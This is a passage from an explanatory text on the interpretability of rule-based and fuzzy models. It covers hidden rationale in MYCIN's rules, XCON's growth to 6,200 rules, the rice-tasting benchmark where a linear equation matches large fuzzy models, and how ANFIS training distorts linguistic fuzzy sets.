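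Even a short rule can be puzzling when the reason for it is missing. One of MYCIN's rules is not to prescribe tetracycline to a patient under 8. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls writing an essay in April 1975 on why this rule was so difficult to understand. The rule exists because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. Someone who knows this also knows when to break the rule, because discoloured teeth matter less than an infection that might kill the child. The rule alone doesn't show when an exception would be justified.

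When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often couldn't. The steps missing from a rule may therefore never have been in its author's mind, and an expert may be unable to explain a rule even if it matches what they think.

Strategy is harder to see, because it hides in conditions that look like medical evidence. Rule 535 has five conditions. If they all hold, the organisms might be *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2). In print the conditions all look alike, but they do different jobs:

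| Condition | Its job |
|---|---|
| The infection is meningitis | Sets the context, and makes the program settle this question first |
| There is only circumstantial evidence | Sets the context |
| The meningitis is bacterial | Sets the context, and comes up only after meningitis itself |
| The patient is over 17 | Prevents a pointless question about a child's drinking |
| The patient is an alcoholic | Is the evidence that the rule is about |

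The order of a rule's conditions matters in MYCIN, even though it makes no logical difference when they are joined by AND, because the program checks them from top to bottom and turns each unknown one into a goal. Swapping the first and third conditions would make the program investigate the type of meningitis before establishing that the patient had meningitis. Swapping the last two would make it investigate drinking before checking the patient's age. After either swap, the rule would still hold for the same patients, and its English translation would look just as sensible.

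The age condition can also mislead a reader about medicine. It rests on a social assumption that patients under 18 are not alcoholics, but it seems to mean that alcoholism only becomes a risk factor at 18. Clancey suggests that relations like this one should carry certainty factors, since they are not true by definition.

The medical reason is missing too. Alcoholics can inhale secretions carrying organisms that normally live in the mouth and throat. These organisms can start an infection in the lungs, and the patient's weakened defences let it spread. Clancey wrote a small program that printed explanations of this kind for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. The program first had to remove the screening and context conditions, which left only one condition to explain in the vast majority of rules.

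Some of MYCIN's behaviour has no rationale. The program tries the rules for a goal in numerical order, which is the order in which people entered them. It may therefore ask about alcoholism before steroids only because rule 535 comes before rule 543. Students who took the order of the questions as a model of how to reason would just be learning the order in which the rules were entered.

The certainty factors are also harder to interpret than they look. According to Clancey, the factors in causal rules generally combine a judgement of how strongly the evidence points to an organism with a judgement of how important it is to consider that organism when choosing treatment. A factor of 0.4 could therefore mean a fairly likely cause, or a less likely one that would be dangerous to miss.

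In MYCIN, the term "significance" came to cover both evidence of infection and cultures free of contamination, because rule authors used it whenever they wanted to influence the decisions that depended on it. The program still performed correctly. A word in a rule base can therefore lose its clear meaning without an optimiser changing its membership function, simply because several people use it over several years and nobody checks anything except the output.

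*The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) reports that these gaps made the rules difficult for people other than the original authors to modify. Clancey's evidence is his close reading of one system he had worked on, and he did not measure how well readers understood it. Not all of these difficulties come from size, since the tetracycline rule would be just as puzzling if it were the only rule in the program. But the effects of order arise only when rules call on one another, and in a rule base as large as MYCIN's (Clancey quotes a rule numbered 578), a reader can't see them by looking at one rule.

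### From 250 rules to 6,200

Size is easier to study in XCON, because its developers recorded how it grew. Digital let its customers choose from a wide range of components, so most of the machines it sold were one of a kind. XCON took an order, added any missing parts and drew diagrams of how about 90 components should fit together. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began work on it in December 1978, under the name R1, and described its first two years in a 1981 article. McDermott recalls in *The Formative Years* that several earlier attempts at Digital to write a conventional program for the job had failed.

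R1 works forwards. It keeps a description of the parts and the unfinished configuration in a working memory. On each cycle it tests every rule against this memory and applies one whose conditions hold, which changes the memory for the next cycle. When two rules apply and one matches everything the other does and more, R1 applies that more specific rule. This is closer to how people ordinarily read a rule and its exception than the averaging in the dyeing model, which blended the two. But nobody can tell from a general rule alone when it will apply, because a more specific rule may apply instead.

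One rule that McDermott printed has eight conditions, including that the program is placing modules in a box, that the chosen module is a multiplexer terminal interface, and that a suitable slot is free. The conclusion is to start checking whether there is panel space for a multiplexer. A technician could easily follow this rule, but would have to look up the rules for checking panel space to find out what happens next.

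The first version could configure simple orders. McDermott guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed and promised a competent version within months. By September 1979 the rule base had tripled, because the special cases had taken twice as many rules as the basic task. Nobody had foreseen this, partly because the experts tended to notice gaps only when they saw the program make a mistake.

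In late 1979 six experts checked R1's work on 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Digital then expected that R1 would soon configure at least 90% of orders correctly. But between May and December 1980, staff in the assembly plants filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The reports fell fairly evenly into five classes, including wrong rules, missing rules, and false alarms in which the program was right and the person who filed the report was confused. On those figures, wrong or missing rules affected very roughly one order in six.

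Meanwhile McDermott and three colleagues had rewritten the program in a newer version of its rule language. He writes that the old rule base had become convoluted, with redundant rules and cases where many rules did the job of one. The rewrite took about four person-months and cut some 750 rules to 500, though the new version could do more. About 100 of the discarded rules had tested whether a subtask was finished, which turned out to be unnecessary. The team eliminated another 150 or so by removing redundancy, finding suitable generalisations and simplifying the strategy. Both the effort and the reduction surprised McDermott, who had written much of the original.

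The number of rules then grew again. New abilities, such as planning the floor layout and meeting special requests from customers, added about 250 rules, and repairs prompted by the problem reports added about 100. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gives figures for the later years.

| Date | Rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
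| September 1979 | about 750 | Ready for testing by experts |
| June 1980 | about 500 | After the rewrite |
| December 1980 | about 850 | In use at all Digital's US assembly plants |
| 1987 | 6,200 | After seven years of growth |

According to Soloway and colleagues, about half of XCON's rules, some 3,100, were changing every year by 1987. Wright (1993) cites a similar estimate by Digital, published by Bachant in 1988, that 40 to 50% of the program's product knowledge changed annually. Much of the turnover presumably came from new products, so the rule authors could not have prevented it. Soloway and colleagues describe XCON's performance as satisfactory but say that the program was becoming harder to change.

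McDermott's experience in the early years had been better. He found it easy to add a rule once an expert had stated the knowledge, and two substantial extensions required virtually no change to the existing rules. New maintainers with widely varying programming experience needed about three months to learn the rule language before they could make appropriate changes. So at 850 rules, people could still work on one part of the program without much concern for the rest. But they were poor at predicting how much was missing from the program and how much of what it contained was superfluous.

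### Reading a rule and understanding a rule base

At one minute per rule, a person could read all 6,200 of XCON's rules in about 103 hours, and each rule would probably make sense on its own. The interactions are harder to follow, because in principle one rule in any pair can pre-empt the other or change the memory the other depends on. A set of 250 rules contains about 31,000 pairs, and a set of 6,200 contains about 19 million. Most pairs never interact, but a maintainer has to know which ones do to predict the effect of a change.

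Hüllermeier complained about interacting rules in learned models, but XCON suggests that the problem also arises in hand-written ones. Each rule in a large system may match what some expert had in mind, even if nobody understands the whole system. Assilian had the advantage of repairing rules he had written himself, but that advantage weakens as a system grows. Digital took over XCON from Carnegie Mellon in January 1981, with five people assigned to maintain and develop it, and from then on they were working with many rules that someone else had written.

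The comparison with learning is imperfect because McDermott and his colleagues also added rules in response to errors. But a person wrote each new rule for a reason and could explain that reason, at least for a while. The figures also do not show that rules are worse than the alternatives. If Digital had managed to write a conventional program for the same task, with half its contents changing each year, it might have been even harder to maintain.

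Organising a large rule base into groups restores an overview only to the extent that the groups are self-contained. If XCON's 6,200 rules fell into 62 self-contained groups of 100, only about 307,000 pairs of rules would lie within a group, less than 2% of the total. But R1 had grouped its rules by subtask from the beginning, and it still became convoluted. The multiplexer rule exists to pass control from one group to another, so the groups it connects are not fully self-contained.

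McDermott thought that rewriting could also make a program significantly more intelligible once developers had most of the relevant knowledge, and the rewrite that removed a third of the rules supports him. He also expected that one rewrite would not be enough, and within six months the new version had more rules than the one it replaced. Digital later developed a new rule language, RIME, to make the program easier to maintain, and in 1987 it was rewriting XCON in it. Soloway and colleagues made their assessment during this work, so it concerns the potential for easier maintenance and cannot show that Digital achieved it.

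To write down what the rules had left implicit, Clancey and his colleagues rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, which keeps the diagnostic strategy in separate rules about how to use the medical ones. One of these strategy rules is to pursue the common causes of a disease before any unusual ones. A reader can learn the strategy from such rules instead of inferring it from the order of conditions in hundreds of others. Establishing what the original rules were for took many hours with the people who wrote them. Clancey also warns that this approach requires experts to classify their own knowledge, which they may need considerable help to do. He still defended rules. Their uniform format had let the team build and test MYCIN quickly, and because the knowledge was explicit, he could examine it and find what was missing.

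Tracing tools such as WHY and HOW restore some of the lost transparency by picking out the few rules that matter in one case. That may be enough for a doctor with a single patient, but a maintainer about to change a rule needs to know all the cases the change will affect, including those nobody has run yet. Maintainers usually make the change and test it instead, as McDermott did when he corrected R1's rules and reran the failed orders.

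## Rice tasting: large fuzzy models against a linear equation

XCON grew to thousands of rules because Digital sold many components and kept changing them, but a fuzzy model can become very large with only a handful of inputs if its designer writes a rule for every combination of the words describing them. One fuzzy model from the 1990s used 243 fitted numbers to predict experts' overall opinion of a rice from five other scores. Using the same data, Roubos and Babuška (2003) found in *Comments on the Benchmarks* that a linear equation with five numbers predicted better than most of the published fuzzy models.

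### Five scores and 243 rules

The data come from sensory tests of 105 kinds of rice grown in Japan. A panel, usually of 24 experts, scores each rice for flavour, appearance, taste, stickiness and toughness, and also gives it an overall score, which the models have to predict. All six scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Ishibuchi, Nozaki and colleagues published a fuzzy model of these data in 1994, and several other groups then used the data as a benchmark for comparing methods.

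The 1994 model was a zero-order TSK system, so each rule ended in a constant. A rule might be "IF flavour is medium AND appearance is high AND taste is high AND stickiness is medium AND toughness is low THEN the overall score is 0.8". An algorithm adjusted the constants step by step to reduce the error.

A complete grid has one rule for every combination of terms, taking one term from each input. With n inputs and K terms for each, that makes Kⁿ rules, because every added input multiplies the count by K. Three terms on five inputs give 3⁵ = 243 rules, which matches the number of parameters that Roubos and Babuška report for the 1994 model. Five terms on ten inputs give 9,765,625 rules, which would take more than 18 years to read at one rule a minute, day and night.

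A linear equation grows much more slowly because each new input adds only one coefficient. Including the constant, it has six parameters for five inputs and eleven for ten.

The grid model has 243 constants for 105 rices, more than two per rice, so it can easily fit chance features of the sample. The overlap of the fuzzy sets reduces this problem somewhat, because one rice can help to determine several constants.

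### Rules with two conclusions

Designers can avoid the complete grid by writing rules only where there are data. The Wang–Mendel method, published in 1992, turns each training example into a rule by picking the best-fitting term for each of the example's values. If several examples produce the same IF part, the method keeps only the rule that fits its example best. The rule base therefore can't have more rules than examples.

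Cordón and Herrera (2000), in *A Proposal for Improving the Accuracy of Linguistic Modeling*, started from methods of this kind. They wanted a Mamdani system that predicted better than the usual ones but that people could still read. Their approach, accurate linguistic modelling, allows a rule to have two terms in its conclusion if the examples in its region support both. They interpret such a rule as "IF taste is high AND stickiness is low THEN the overall score is between medium and high".

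The program treats this as two ordinary rules with the same conditions. Both fire to the same degree, so the program averages their conclusions with equal weight. If "medium" is centred on 0.5 and "high" on 0.7, the result is 0.6. The designers intend this average and have a phrase for it, whereas the averaging of two rules' conclusions in the dyeing model was an accident that a reader would probably not expect.

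The phrase is fair, though a reader could take it too loosely. "Between" suggests that the score could fall anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, whereas the rule on its own always gives the midpoint, 0.6. In effect, the designers have added an unnamed output term there. The reading also depends on the program turning each rule's conclusion into a number before averaging the results. According to Cordón and Herrera, overlaying the output sets first, as the Mamdani version of the fan does, would cancel the influence of one of the two terms.

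They also choose the rules as a group. The method first generates many candidate rules and splits every double rule into two single ones. A genetic algorithm, an evolutionary search, then looks for the subset that predicts best. It represents each subset as a string of ones and zeros, with a one for every rule to keep. It works with 61 strings at a time for 500 generations, recombining and randomly altering them and favouring those with low error on the training data.

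This selection can affect a rule's meaning more than a second conclusion does. Cordón and Herrera point out that a rule may be selected because it works well with its neighbours, even if another rule fits its own region better. That helps the prediction, but someone who reads the rule alone learns something slightly wrong about the rices it describes. The same thing happened with the fan, where conclusions of −20 and 230 could average to a sensible speed. The problem is milder here because the available words don't let a rule conclude anything beyond "very low" or "very high".

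In *ALM*, an earlier paper on the approach, Cordón and Herrera tested the method on the rice data. They randomly divided the rices into 75 for training and 30 for testing, and repeated this ten times. They compared their method with Wang–Mendel, with a method by Nozaki and colleagues that allows two rules for every combination of terms, and with NEFPROX, which uses a training method from neural networks. The table gives the average results. The errors are mean squared errors, twice the published figures because the paper reports half the mean squared error.

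| Method | Terms per variable | Rules | Error on test rices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozaki and colleagues | 2 | 64 | 0.0197 |
| Wang–Mendel | 2 | 15 | 0.0262 |
| NEFPROX | 2 | 15 | 0.0114 |
| Accurate linguistic modelling | 2 | 5 | 0.0080 |
| Nozaki and colleagues | 3 | 364.8 | 0.0064 |
| Wang–Mendel | 3 | 23 | 0.0075 |
| NEFPROX | 3 | 32.2 | 0.0129 |
| Accurate linguistic modelling | 3 | 12.2 | 0.0058 |

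Accurate linguistic modelling had the fewest rules and the lowest error with either number of terms. Most of the improvement came from rule selection, which with two terms reduced the rules from 19.8 to 5 on average and the test error from 0.0482 to 0.0080. None of the 20 final models contained a rule with two conclusions, so these results provide no evidence that such rules help. Some two-conclusion rules did remain after selection on an artificial function of two inputs, where the method produced 55 rules, compared with 49 from Wang–Mendel, and had a test error about 40% lower.

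The Wang–Mendel figures also show that, with three terms per input, the 75 training rices fall mainly into about 23 of the grid's 243 regions. A model with a constant for every region has to set many of those constants from little or no data.

In this table, going from two terms to three lowers the error of accurate linguistic modelling by about a quarter but more than doubles the number of rules. This suggests a trade-off between accuracy and readability. But the table includes only fuzzy models, so it can't show whether the problem needed rules at all.

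### A linear equation

Roubos and Babuška, who worked at Delft University of Technology, began by plotting the scores against each other. The overall score rose almost in a straight line with some of the inputs. They then tried every subset of the inputs in a linear equation, again with 75 rices for training and 30 for testing, and found the lowest average error over ten runs with this one:

overall = 0.1490 × flavour + 0.1615 × appearance + 0.5464 × taste + 0.2561 × stickiness − 0.0631.

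Its mean squared error on the test rices was 0.0014. This figure may not be directly comparable with the table above, because Roubos and Babuška converted other people's errors to the measure that Cordón and Herrera used. If that measure was again half the mean squared error, the true figure is 0.0028, which would still be only about half the lowest error in the table.

Even the equation overall = 1.0879 × taste, with a single fitted number, had an error of 0.0021. Roubos and Babuška say this is as good as the best fuzzy model in the 2000 paper and related work by the same researchers. Some of the published fuzzy models fitted even their training rices much worse than the linear equation did. Others seem to have overfitted, with errors up to 30 times larger on the test rices than on the training rices.

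The 1994 model with its 243 constants was a stronger competitor, and it apparently did slightly better than the linear equation. To see whether some curvature was missing, Roubos and Babuška allowed products of two inputs and arrived at a bilinear equation with four numbers:

overall = 0.1371 × appearance + 0.5804 × taste + 0.3332 × flavour × stickiness + 0.1941 × stickiness × toughness.

The linear equation was marginally more accurate than the best fuzzy model in the literature. The margin shouldn't carry much weight, because five inputs and their ten pairwise products can form more than 32,000 equations. Picking a good one from so many tends to overstate its accuracy, particularly with only 30 test rices in each run. Still, a model clearly doesn't need 243 constants to reach that level of accuracy.

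Roubos and Babuška also built a fuzzy model, a first-order TSK system with two rules:

- IF stickiness is low THEN overall = 0.1243 × flavour + 0.6017 × taste + 0.2757 × stickiness − 0.0074.
- IF stickiness is high THEN overall = 0.2059 × flavour + 0.6774 × taste + 0.2335 × stickiness − 0.0651.

The fuzzy model performed as well as the linear equation and did not need the score for appearance. According to the paper's conclusion, the fuzzy model was slightly better, but according to its detailed results, the two performed identically. With more rules, the error on the test rices rose quickly.

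The models make nearly the same prediction for a rice that scores 0.5 on everything. The linear equation and both TSK rules predict 0.493, so it makes no difference how the system weights the rules, and the bilinear equation predicts 0.491. The two rules differ on flavour, which counts for more when the rice is sticky. The product of flavour and stickiness in the bilinear equation has the same effect. The data may therefore contain a small interaction, which two rules are enough to express.

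Cordón and Herrera had called the problem very complex because it has many relevant variables and nonlinear relationships. It was easier than that, probably because the same panel supplied both the inputs and the output. Experts who have just judged a rice on five qualities probably form their overall opinion by something like a weighted average. A problem with many variables can still be easy to model if their effects mostly add up.

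### More rules than data points

The rice data were not the only weak benchmark. Roubos and Babuška also examined four artificial functions that Cordón, Herrera and their co-authors had used repeatedly. One of them is

F(x, z) = x² + z² − cos(18x) − cos(18z), with x and z between −1 and 1.

The function's graph is a shallow bowl covered in regular ripples. Each cosine completes nearly six waves between −1 and 1, so a grid with a separate term for every crest and trough needs about 12 terms per input, or 144 rules. Cordón, Herrera and their co-authors had published models of this function with between 200 and 3,000 rules, although there were only 1,681 training points. The largest models have nearly two rules per training point, so a table of the training data would be shorter and have no errors at those points.

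The same group had also published much smaller models, with 7 to 15 rules, which are far too few to capture all the ripples. Their errors on the training points were only 5 to 18% lower than the error from always predicting the average output. A model with nine rules had a larger error on new points than this constant prediction had on the training points. It therefore described the function no better than a single number would, even if its rules were short and easy to read.

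Another of the functions, x² + z², is itself a polynomial, so polynomial regression recovers it with zero error. One published TSK system had used 49 rules for it, and Roubos and Babuška got about the same accuracy with four.

The artificial tasks were even easier because the training points contained no noise and lay on a regular grid covering the whole range. Real measurements are rarely spread so evenly. Roubos and Babuška suggest training on random points and testing on the grid, which would show how a model behaves where training data are sparse.

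Roubos and Babuška mainly recommend treating a linear model's accuracy as the minimum a fuzzy model must achieve. A simple baseline is particularly important for readable models, because the error alone doesn't show whether the extra rules are useful. The five-rule rice model looks excellent beside the 64-rule one, and only a comparison with a non-fuzzy model shows that both predict poorly. Roubos and Babuška also ask for comparisons with the best non-fuzzy methods, to show how much more accuracy is possible than the rules achieve.

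Such comparisons are still needed. *Correctness and Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian TSK Fuzzy Regression* (2026) tests several ways of fitting TSK rules. Rules fitted by least squares accounted for 95.7%, 92.3% and 78.6% of the variation in three sets of results, and more elaborate Bayesian versions did no better. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, reached 99.8%, 96.9% and 90.3%. Without the random forest for comparison, a reader could easily have taken the least-squares figures for the limit of what the data allow.

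### Are equations as readable as rules?

Defenders of linguistic models can accept the errors and still argue that the equation is less readable. In *Author's reply*, Cordón and Herrera (2003) identify this as one of two points in dispute; the other is whether the test problems are too simple. They say their critics consider linguistic models, TSK models and linear equations equally interpretable. They agree with some of the critics' opinions and disagree with others.

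Cordón and Herrera's earlier work tends to favour rules expressed in words. In the 2000 paper, they wrote that modellers who turn to TSK or approximate systems for accuracy lose much of the model's descriptive power. In the 2003 overview with Casillas and others, they also preferred constants to equations in the conclusions of rules. *FRULER* (2015), which presents a later method for learning TSK rules, takes the opposite view and describes linear conclusions as an easy way to understand how the inputs relate to the output.

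Roubos and Babuška say that the linear equation, the bilinear equation and the two TSK rules for the rice data are all transparent and easy to interpret. This is narrower than the claim attributed to them, that equations are always as readable as rules. They come closer to that general claim when they discuss one of the artificial functions. They approximated it with a table of 49 numbers, then translated the table into words. If a number belonged partly to "medium" and partly to "large", they wrote both terms, as in a rule with two conclusions. The result resembled Cordón and Herrera's rule base, but the table was five times as accurate. Any table of numbers can therefore be described in such words, even if the model doesn't calculate with them.

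The linear equation's output is clearly easier to predict than a fuzzy model's. If a rice's taste score rises by 0.1 and nothing else changes, the predicted overall score rises by 0.055, whatever the other scores are. To find the effect of the same change in a fuzzy model with five rules, a reader must calculate the membership of each value, the firing strength of each rule and a weighted average, and the result depends on the rice's initial scores. However, a fuzzy rule such as "if taste and appearance are high, the rice is good" is easier to remember than the equation, and may be precise enough for a cook.

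Coefficients can mislead too. The weight on taste is 0.5464 in the equation with four inputs and 1.0879, about twice as large, in the equation that uses taste alone. Rices that taste good presumably tend to score well on the other qualities, so when taste is the only input, its coefficient also includes their effects. The two equations therefore give different estimates of how much taste matters, though both predict well. The bilinear equation is even harder to interpret because the effect of flavour depends on stickiness. Raising flavour by 0.1 adds 0.007 to the prediction if stickiness is 0.2 and 0.030 if it is 0.9. Roubos and Babuška expect that experts would have no difficulty with this, but they did not check with any experts.

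Even if rules are generally easier to read than equations, hardly anyone would study 243 rules, or even 64, instead of a one-line equation that predicts about as well or better. The choice between five linguistic rules and five coefficients is closer, and it depends on whether the reader wants a rough description of good rice or an accurate prediction for a particular rice.

### Where a simple equation is not enough

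On the rice data, the large fuzzy models were no more accurate than a simpler model. These data are close to the best possible case for a simple model. The relation is nearly linear, so restricting the search to linear equations adds almost no approximation error, in Dziugaite and colleagues' terms. With only 75 training rices, the restriction also helps prevent fitting to noise. Both advantages would disappear on a problem with a strongly curved relation and plentiful data. The rippled bowl shows how badly a few rules can do when the relation is complicated.

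The 2000 paper includes a practical example where the baseline performed worse. A Spanish electricity company wanted to estimate the length of low-voltage line in villages without measuring it, because one company may serve more than 10,000 small settlements. Cordón and Herrera had measurements from 495 villages and used two inputs, the number of inhabitants and the average distance from the centre to the three furthest customers. They trained the models on 396 villages and tested them on the other 99.

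Their linguistic models clearly outperformed linear, exponential and polynomial regression, though the accurate ones had up to 38 rules, which is a fair amount to read. The best model used seven terms per variable and had a test error of 167,061, practically the same as a neural network's 167,092. The result comes from a single random split, so the tiny lead over the neural network is not meaningful. Roubos and Babuška did not have the data, so they could not check whether a better-chosen simple model would have matched the linguistic models.

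In the drone experiment of Ahmari and colleagues, the TSK rules also captured a pattern that linear regression missed. Only comparisons over many data sets can show how often problems resemble the rice and how often they resemble the villages or the drone. *A Comparative Analysis of Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 methods on a whole repository of benchmark problems.

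## Neuro-fuzzy training: what error minimisation does to the words

The two TSK rules that Roubos and Babuška fitted to the rice data each made a sensible prediction on its own. Nothing guarantees this when an algorithm fits TSK rules, and it becomes less likely when the algorithm can also reshape the fuzzy sets. Neuro-fuzzy systems let an algorithm do both. They arrange a fuzzy system's calculations as the layers of a neural network, so that neural network training methods can adjust the numbers in the rules. The best-known design is the adaptive-network-based fuzzy inference system, which Jang (1993) introduced in *ANFIS*. IEEE's *Fuzzy neural networks* still describes it as the most widely adopted one.

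### How ANFIS learns

ANFIS is a TSK system drawn as a network with five layers. For the two-rule fan at 28 °C, the layers do the following:

1. The first layer computes the memberships, 0.7 for "warm" and 0.3 for "hot".
2. The second multiplies the memberships within each rule to get its firing strength. The fan's rules have one condition each, so the strengths are also 0.7 and 0.3.
3. The third divides each strength by their total. The total here is 1, so nothing changes, but at 18 °C this step turns the warm rule's 0.3 into 1.
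4. The fourth multiplies each normalised strength by the rule's conclusion, giving 28 and 27.
5. The fifth adds the results to get 55.

This is the same calculation as before, but the layout shows how each number affects the output. An algorithm needs this information to correct the numbers.

Training alternates between the conclusions and the curves. While the curves stay fixed, the output is a weighted sum of the conclusions, so least squares can find the best conclusions in a single calculation. If each row of a matrix Φ holds the normalised firing strengths for one training example, and t is the list of recorded outputs, the best constant conclusions are

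f = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀt.

The curves affect the output in a more complicated way, so ANFIS adjusts them by gradient descent. It calculates how the squared error would change if a parameter moved slightly, then moves the parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error. For a single example with output y and recorded value t, the effect of rule r's firing strength wᵣ on the squared error is

∂(y − t)²/∂wᵣ = 2(y − t)(fᵣ − y)/Σw.

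Suppose the recorded speed at 28 °C is 60, while the fan's output is 55. The formula gives +150 for the warm rule and −350 for the hot rule, so the error falls if 28 °C counts as less warm and more hot. Moving the peak of "hot" from 35 to about 33.3 °C would remove the error. The algorithm therefore redefines "hot" to correct the fan speed, regardless of whether anyone finds 28 °C hot.

A shift of less than two degrees does little harm, but training consists of many such steps, and none of them depends on what the words mean. Neither does the choice of which version of the curves to keep. If training has begun to overfit, MathWorks' MATLAB documentation, *Neuro-Adaptive Learning and ANFIS*, recommends the parameters with the lowest error on a separate validation set.

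The training method has changed little. Paparimoghadamborazjani and Kazemi (2022), in *ANFIS-based prediction of power generation for combined cycle power plant*, still combined gradient descent with least squares. Many later systems use smooth bell-shaped membership functions because a triangle's slope is undefined at its corners. *SoftTri* (September 2026) proposes a rounded triangle that is meant to stay local, like an ordinary triangle, but be smooth enough for gradient descent.

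Authors still attach words to the trained curves. *Fuzzy Neural Network Performance and Interpretability of Quantum Wavefunction Probability Predictions* (2025) labels them "low", "medium" and "high". For the two best models, it explains the shapes of "medium" and "high" by the rise in the predicted probability. That rise is a property of the output, so the explanation doesn't show which positions count as "medium".

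### A fan whose rules cancel

Suppose that training has widened both of the fan's curves until they almost coincide. Between 25 and 35 °C, the normalised strength of "warm" falls only from 0.509 to 0.464, and that of "hot" rises only from 0.491 to 0.536. The conclusions are now −500 and +600. At the two ends, the outputs are

0.509 × (−500) + 0.491 × 600 ≈ 40 and 0.464 × (−500) + 0.536 × 600 ≈ 90.

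In between, the speed rises by 5 per degree, as in the original fan. The two systems have practically the same error on any data from this range, so minimising squared error alone gives no reason to prefer either one. Yet neither new rule describes anything the fan does. "IF temperature is warm THEN fan speed is −500" gives an impossible speed, and the hot rule's speed is more than six times the highest speed the fan reaches.

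Two ordinary Gaussian curves, μ(x) = exp(−(x − c)²/2σ²), produce these numbers if their centres c are at 22 and 32 °C and their widths σ are both 23.4 degrees. The centres are in the right order and in plausible places, but both memberships stay above 0.85 from 25 to 35 °C, so every temperature in that range is almost completely warm and almost completely hot. The least-squares conclusions then have to be enormous and opposite in sign to turn a tiny difference in membership into a difference of 50 in speed.

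A technician would also find this fan much harder to adjust. Raising the warm rule's speed by 10 changes nothing in the original at 35 °C or above, but in the new version it adds about 5 everywhere from 25 to 35 °C. The new conclusions are also more sensitive to errors in the data. Suppose someone fits the rules to the two end readings, and the speed at 25 °C is recorded as 41 instead of 40. The original warm rule changes from 40 to 41, but the new conclusions change from −500 and 600 to about −488 and 590.

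ANFIS may not produce such rules, since the result depends partly on the initial curves. But Khaled and colleagues report that many researchers start with wide curves because this makes training more stable and accurate. They argue that this choice sacrifices some interpretability before training begins.

Ridge regression is a partial remedy. It penalises large conclusions by adding a multiple of the sum of their squares to the error. That sum is 9,700 for the pair 40 and 90 and 610,000 for −500 and 600, so the two fans no longer tie. This discourages absurd conclusions, but the penalty doesn't depend on what the words mean.

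### Separation, coverage and order

To protect the words during training, a program needs a numerical test of the curves. Researchers have proposed several measures of distinguishability, the separation between the fuzzy sets of one variable. The Jaccard index divides the area under both curves at once by the area under at least one of them, so it is 1 for identical sets. Mencar's possibility measure is the highest degree to which any single value belongs to both sets. Both are low when the sets are well separated. A third measure, based on work by Jin, treats each curve as a point defined by its centre and width, and calculates the distance between the two points:

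D = √((c₁ − c₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²).

Here a high value is supposed to mean good separation. These are the scores for "warm" and "hot" in the two fans, using half the base of a triangle as its width:

| Measure | Original fan | Fan with cancelling rules |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Possibility measure | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Distance D, in degrees | 10 | 10 |

The first two measures detect the problem easily. The third misses it because both fans have centres 10 degrees apart and equal widths within each pair. It compares the widths with each other but not with the gap between the centres, and the overlap between two curves depends on their widths relative to that gap.

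Coverage, the requirement that every value belong to at least one set to some minimum degree, limits how far apart the sets can be.

The sets must also keep their order, so that values towards the hot end belong more to "hot" than to "warm". Pota and Esposito, in *Insights into Interpretability of Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, point out that Gaussian curves of unequal width always break this condition somewhere. Suppose "warm" is centred on 25 °C with a width of 10, and "hot" on 35 °C with a width of 3. At 45 °C the memberships are 0.135 and 0.004, so the model treats 45 °C as far more warm than hot. With the original conclusions of 40 and 90, the fan would slow to about 41 at that temperature.

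Pota and Esposito think bell-shaped membership functions are wrong for most words. A bell suits a phrase like "around 37 °C", which has one best value, but "high temperature" applies fully to a whole interval, so they recommend smooth curves with flat tops.

### Penalties and merging

In 1999 Valente de Oliveira added conditions of this kind to the training objective. As Khaled and colleagues summarise his approach, the algorithm minimises

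J + K₁J₁ + K₂J₂,

where J is the prediction error, J₁ and J₂ are penalties for poor coverage and poor distinguishability, and K₁ and K₂ are their weights. Pota and Esposito give one form of the penalties. At each value, the program adds up the memberships in all the sets. If the sum exceeds 1, the square of the excess counts as a penalty for poor distinguishability. If it falls below a chosen threshold, the square of the shortfall counts as a penalty for poor coverage.

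At 25 °C the memberships in the original fan add up to 1, so there is no penalty. In the cancelling fan they add up to 1.95, which gives a penalty of 0.90. The original fan now scores better on the objective, even though the predictions are the same.

Checking that the memberships add up to 1 is not enough. If a program used the normalised strengths 0.509 and 0.491 directly as memberships, they would add up to 1 at every temperature and incur no penalty for poor distinguishability, but the words would be just as useless. The program would also have to require that some temperature be completely warm and another completely hot. Someone must also choose the penalty weights. If they are too small, the penalties may have little effect on training, and if they are too large, accuracy suffers more than necessary.

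In 1998, Setnes, Babuška, Kaymak and van Nauta Lemke instead simplified the rule base after training. When two fuzzy sets are similar enough, their program merges them, and rules that become identical can then be combined. This works well for approximate systems, in which every rule has its own unnamed sets. For example, two triangular sets that peak at 24.3 and 26.1 °C and reach zero 10 degrees from their peaks have a Jaccard index of about 0.71. Replacing both with a single triangle that peaks at 25.2 °C would change few outputs by much and would give the reader one set to name instead of two.

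"Warm" and "hot" in the cancelling fan have the same index, 0.71. Merging them would leave two rules with the same condition, which average to a speed of 50 at every temperature. Refitting the conclusion would improve that constant but wouldn't make the fan respond to temperature again. Merging near-duplicate terms is safe only if the rules don't rely on the small differences between those terms, and after unconstrained training they may.

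### Alternating accuracy and separation

In the study they published in February 2026, Khaled and colleagues try to control separation throughout training without combining it with accuracy in one objective. Their system, X-ANFIS, starts from clusters of similar training examples and turns each cluster into a rule with its own fuzzy set for every input. It then repeats three steps:

- Ridge regression chooses a constant conclusion for each rule.
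- Gradient descent adjusts the centres and widths of the curves to reduce prediction error.
- A separation step moves the centres of neighbouring sets so that the distance D between them approaches a target of 0.50, on inputs rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The widths stay fixed in this step.

The separation step minimises ½(D − 0.50)². If two neighbouring curves have equal widths and centres at 0.40 and 0.50, D is 0.10. With the study's learning rate of 0.1, one step moves the centres to 0.36 and 0.54. The next accuracy step may bring them closer again, and the separation step then pushes them apart. Training stops when the validation error no longer improves, whether or not the sets have reached the target.

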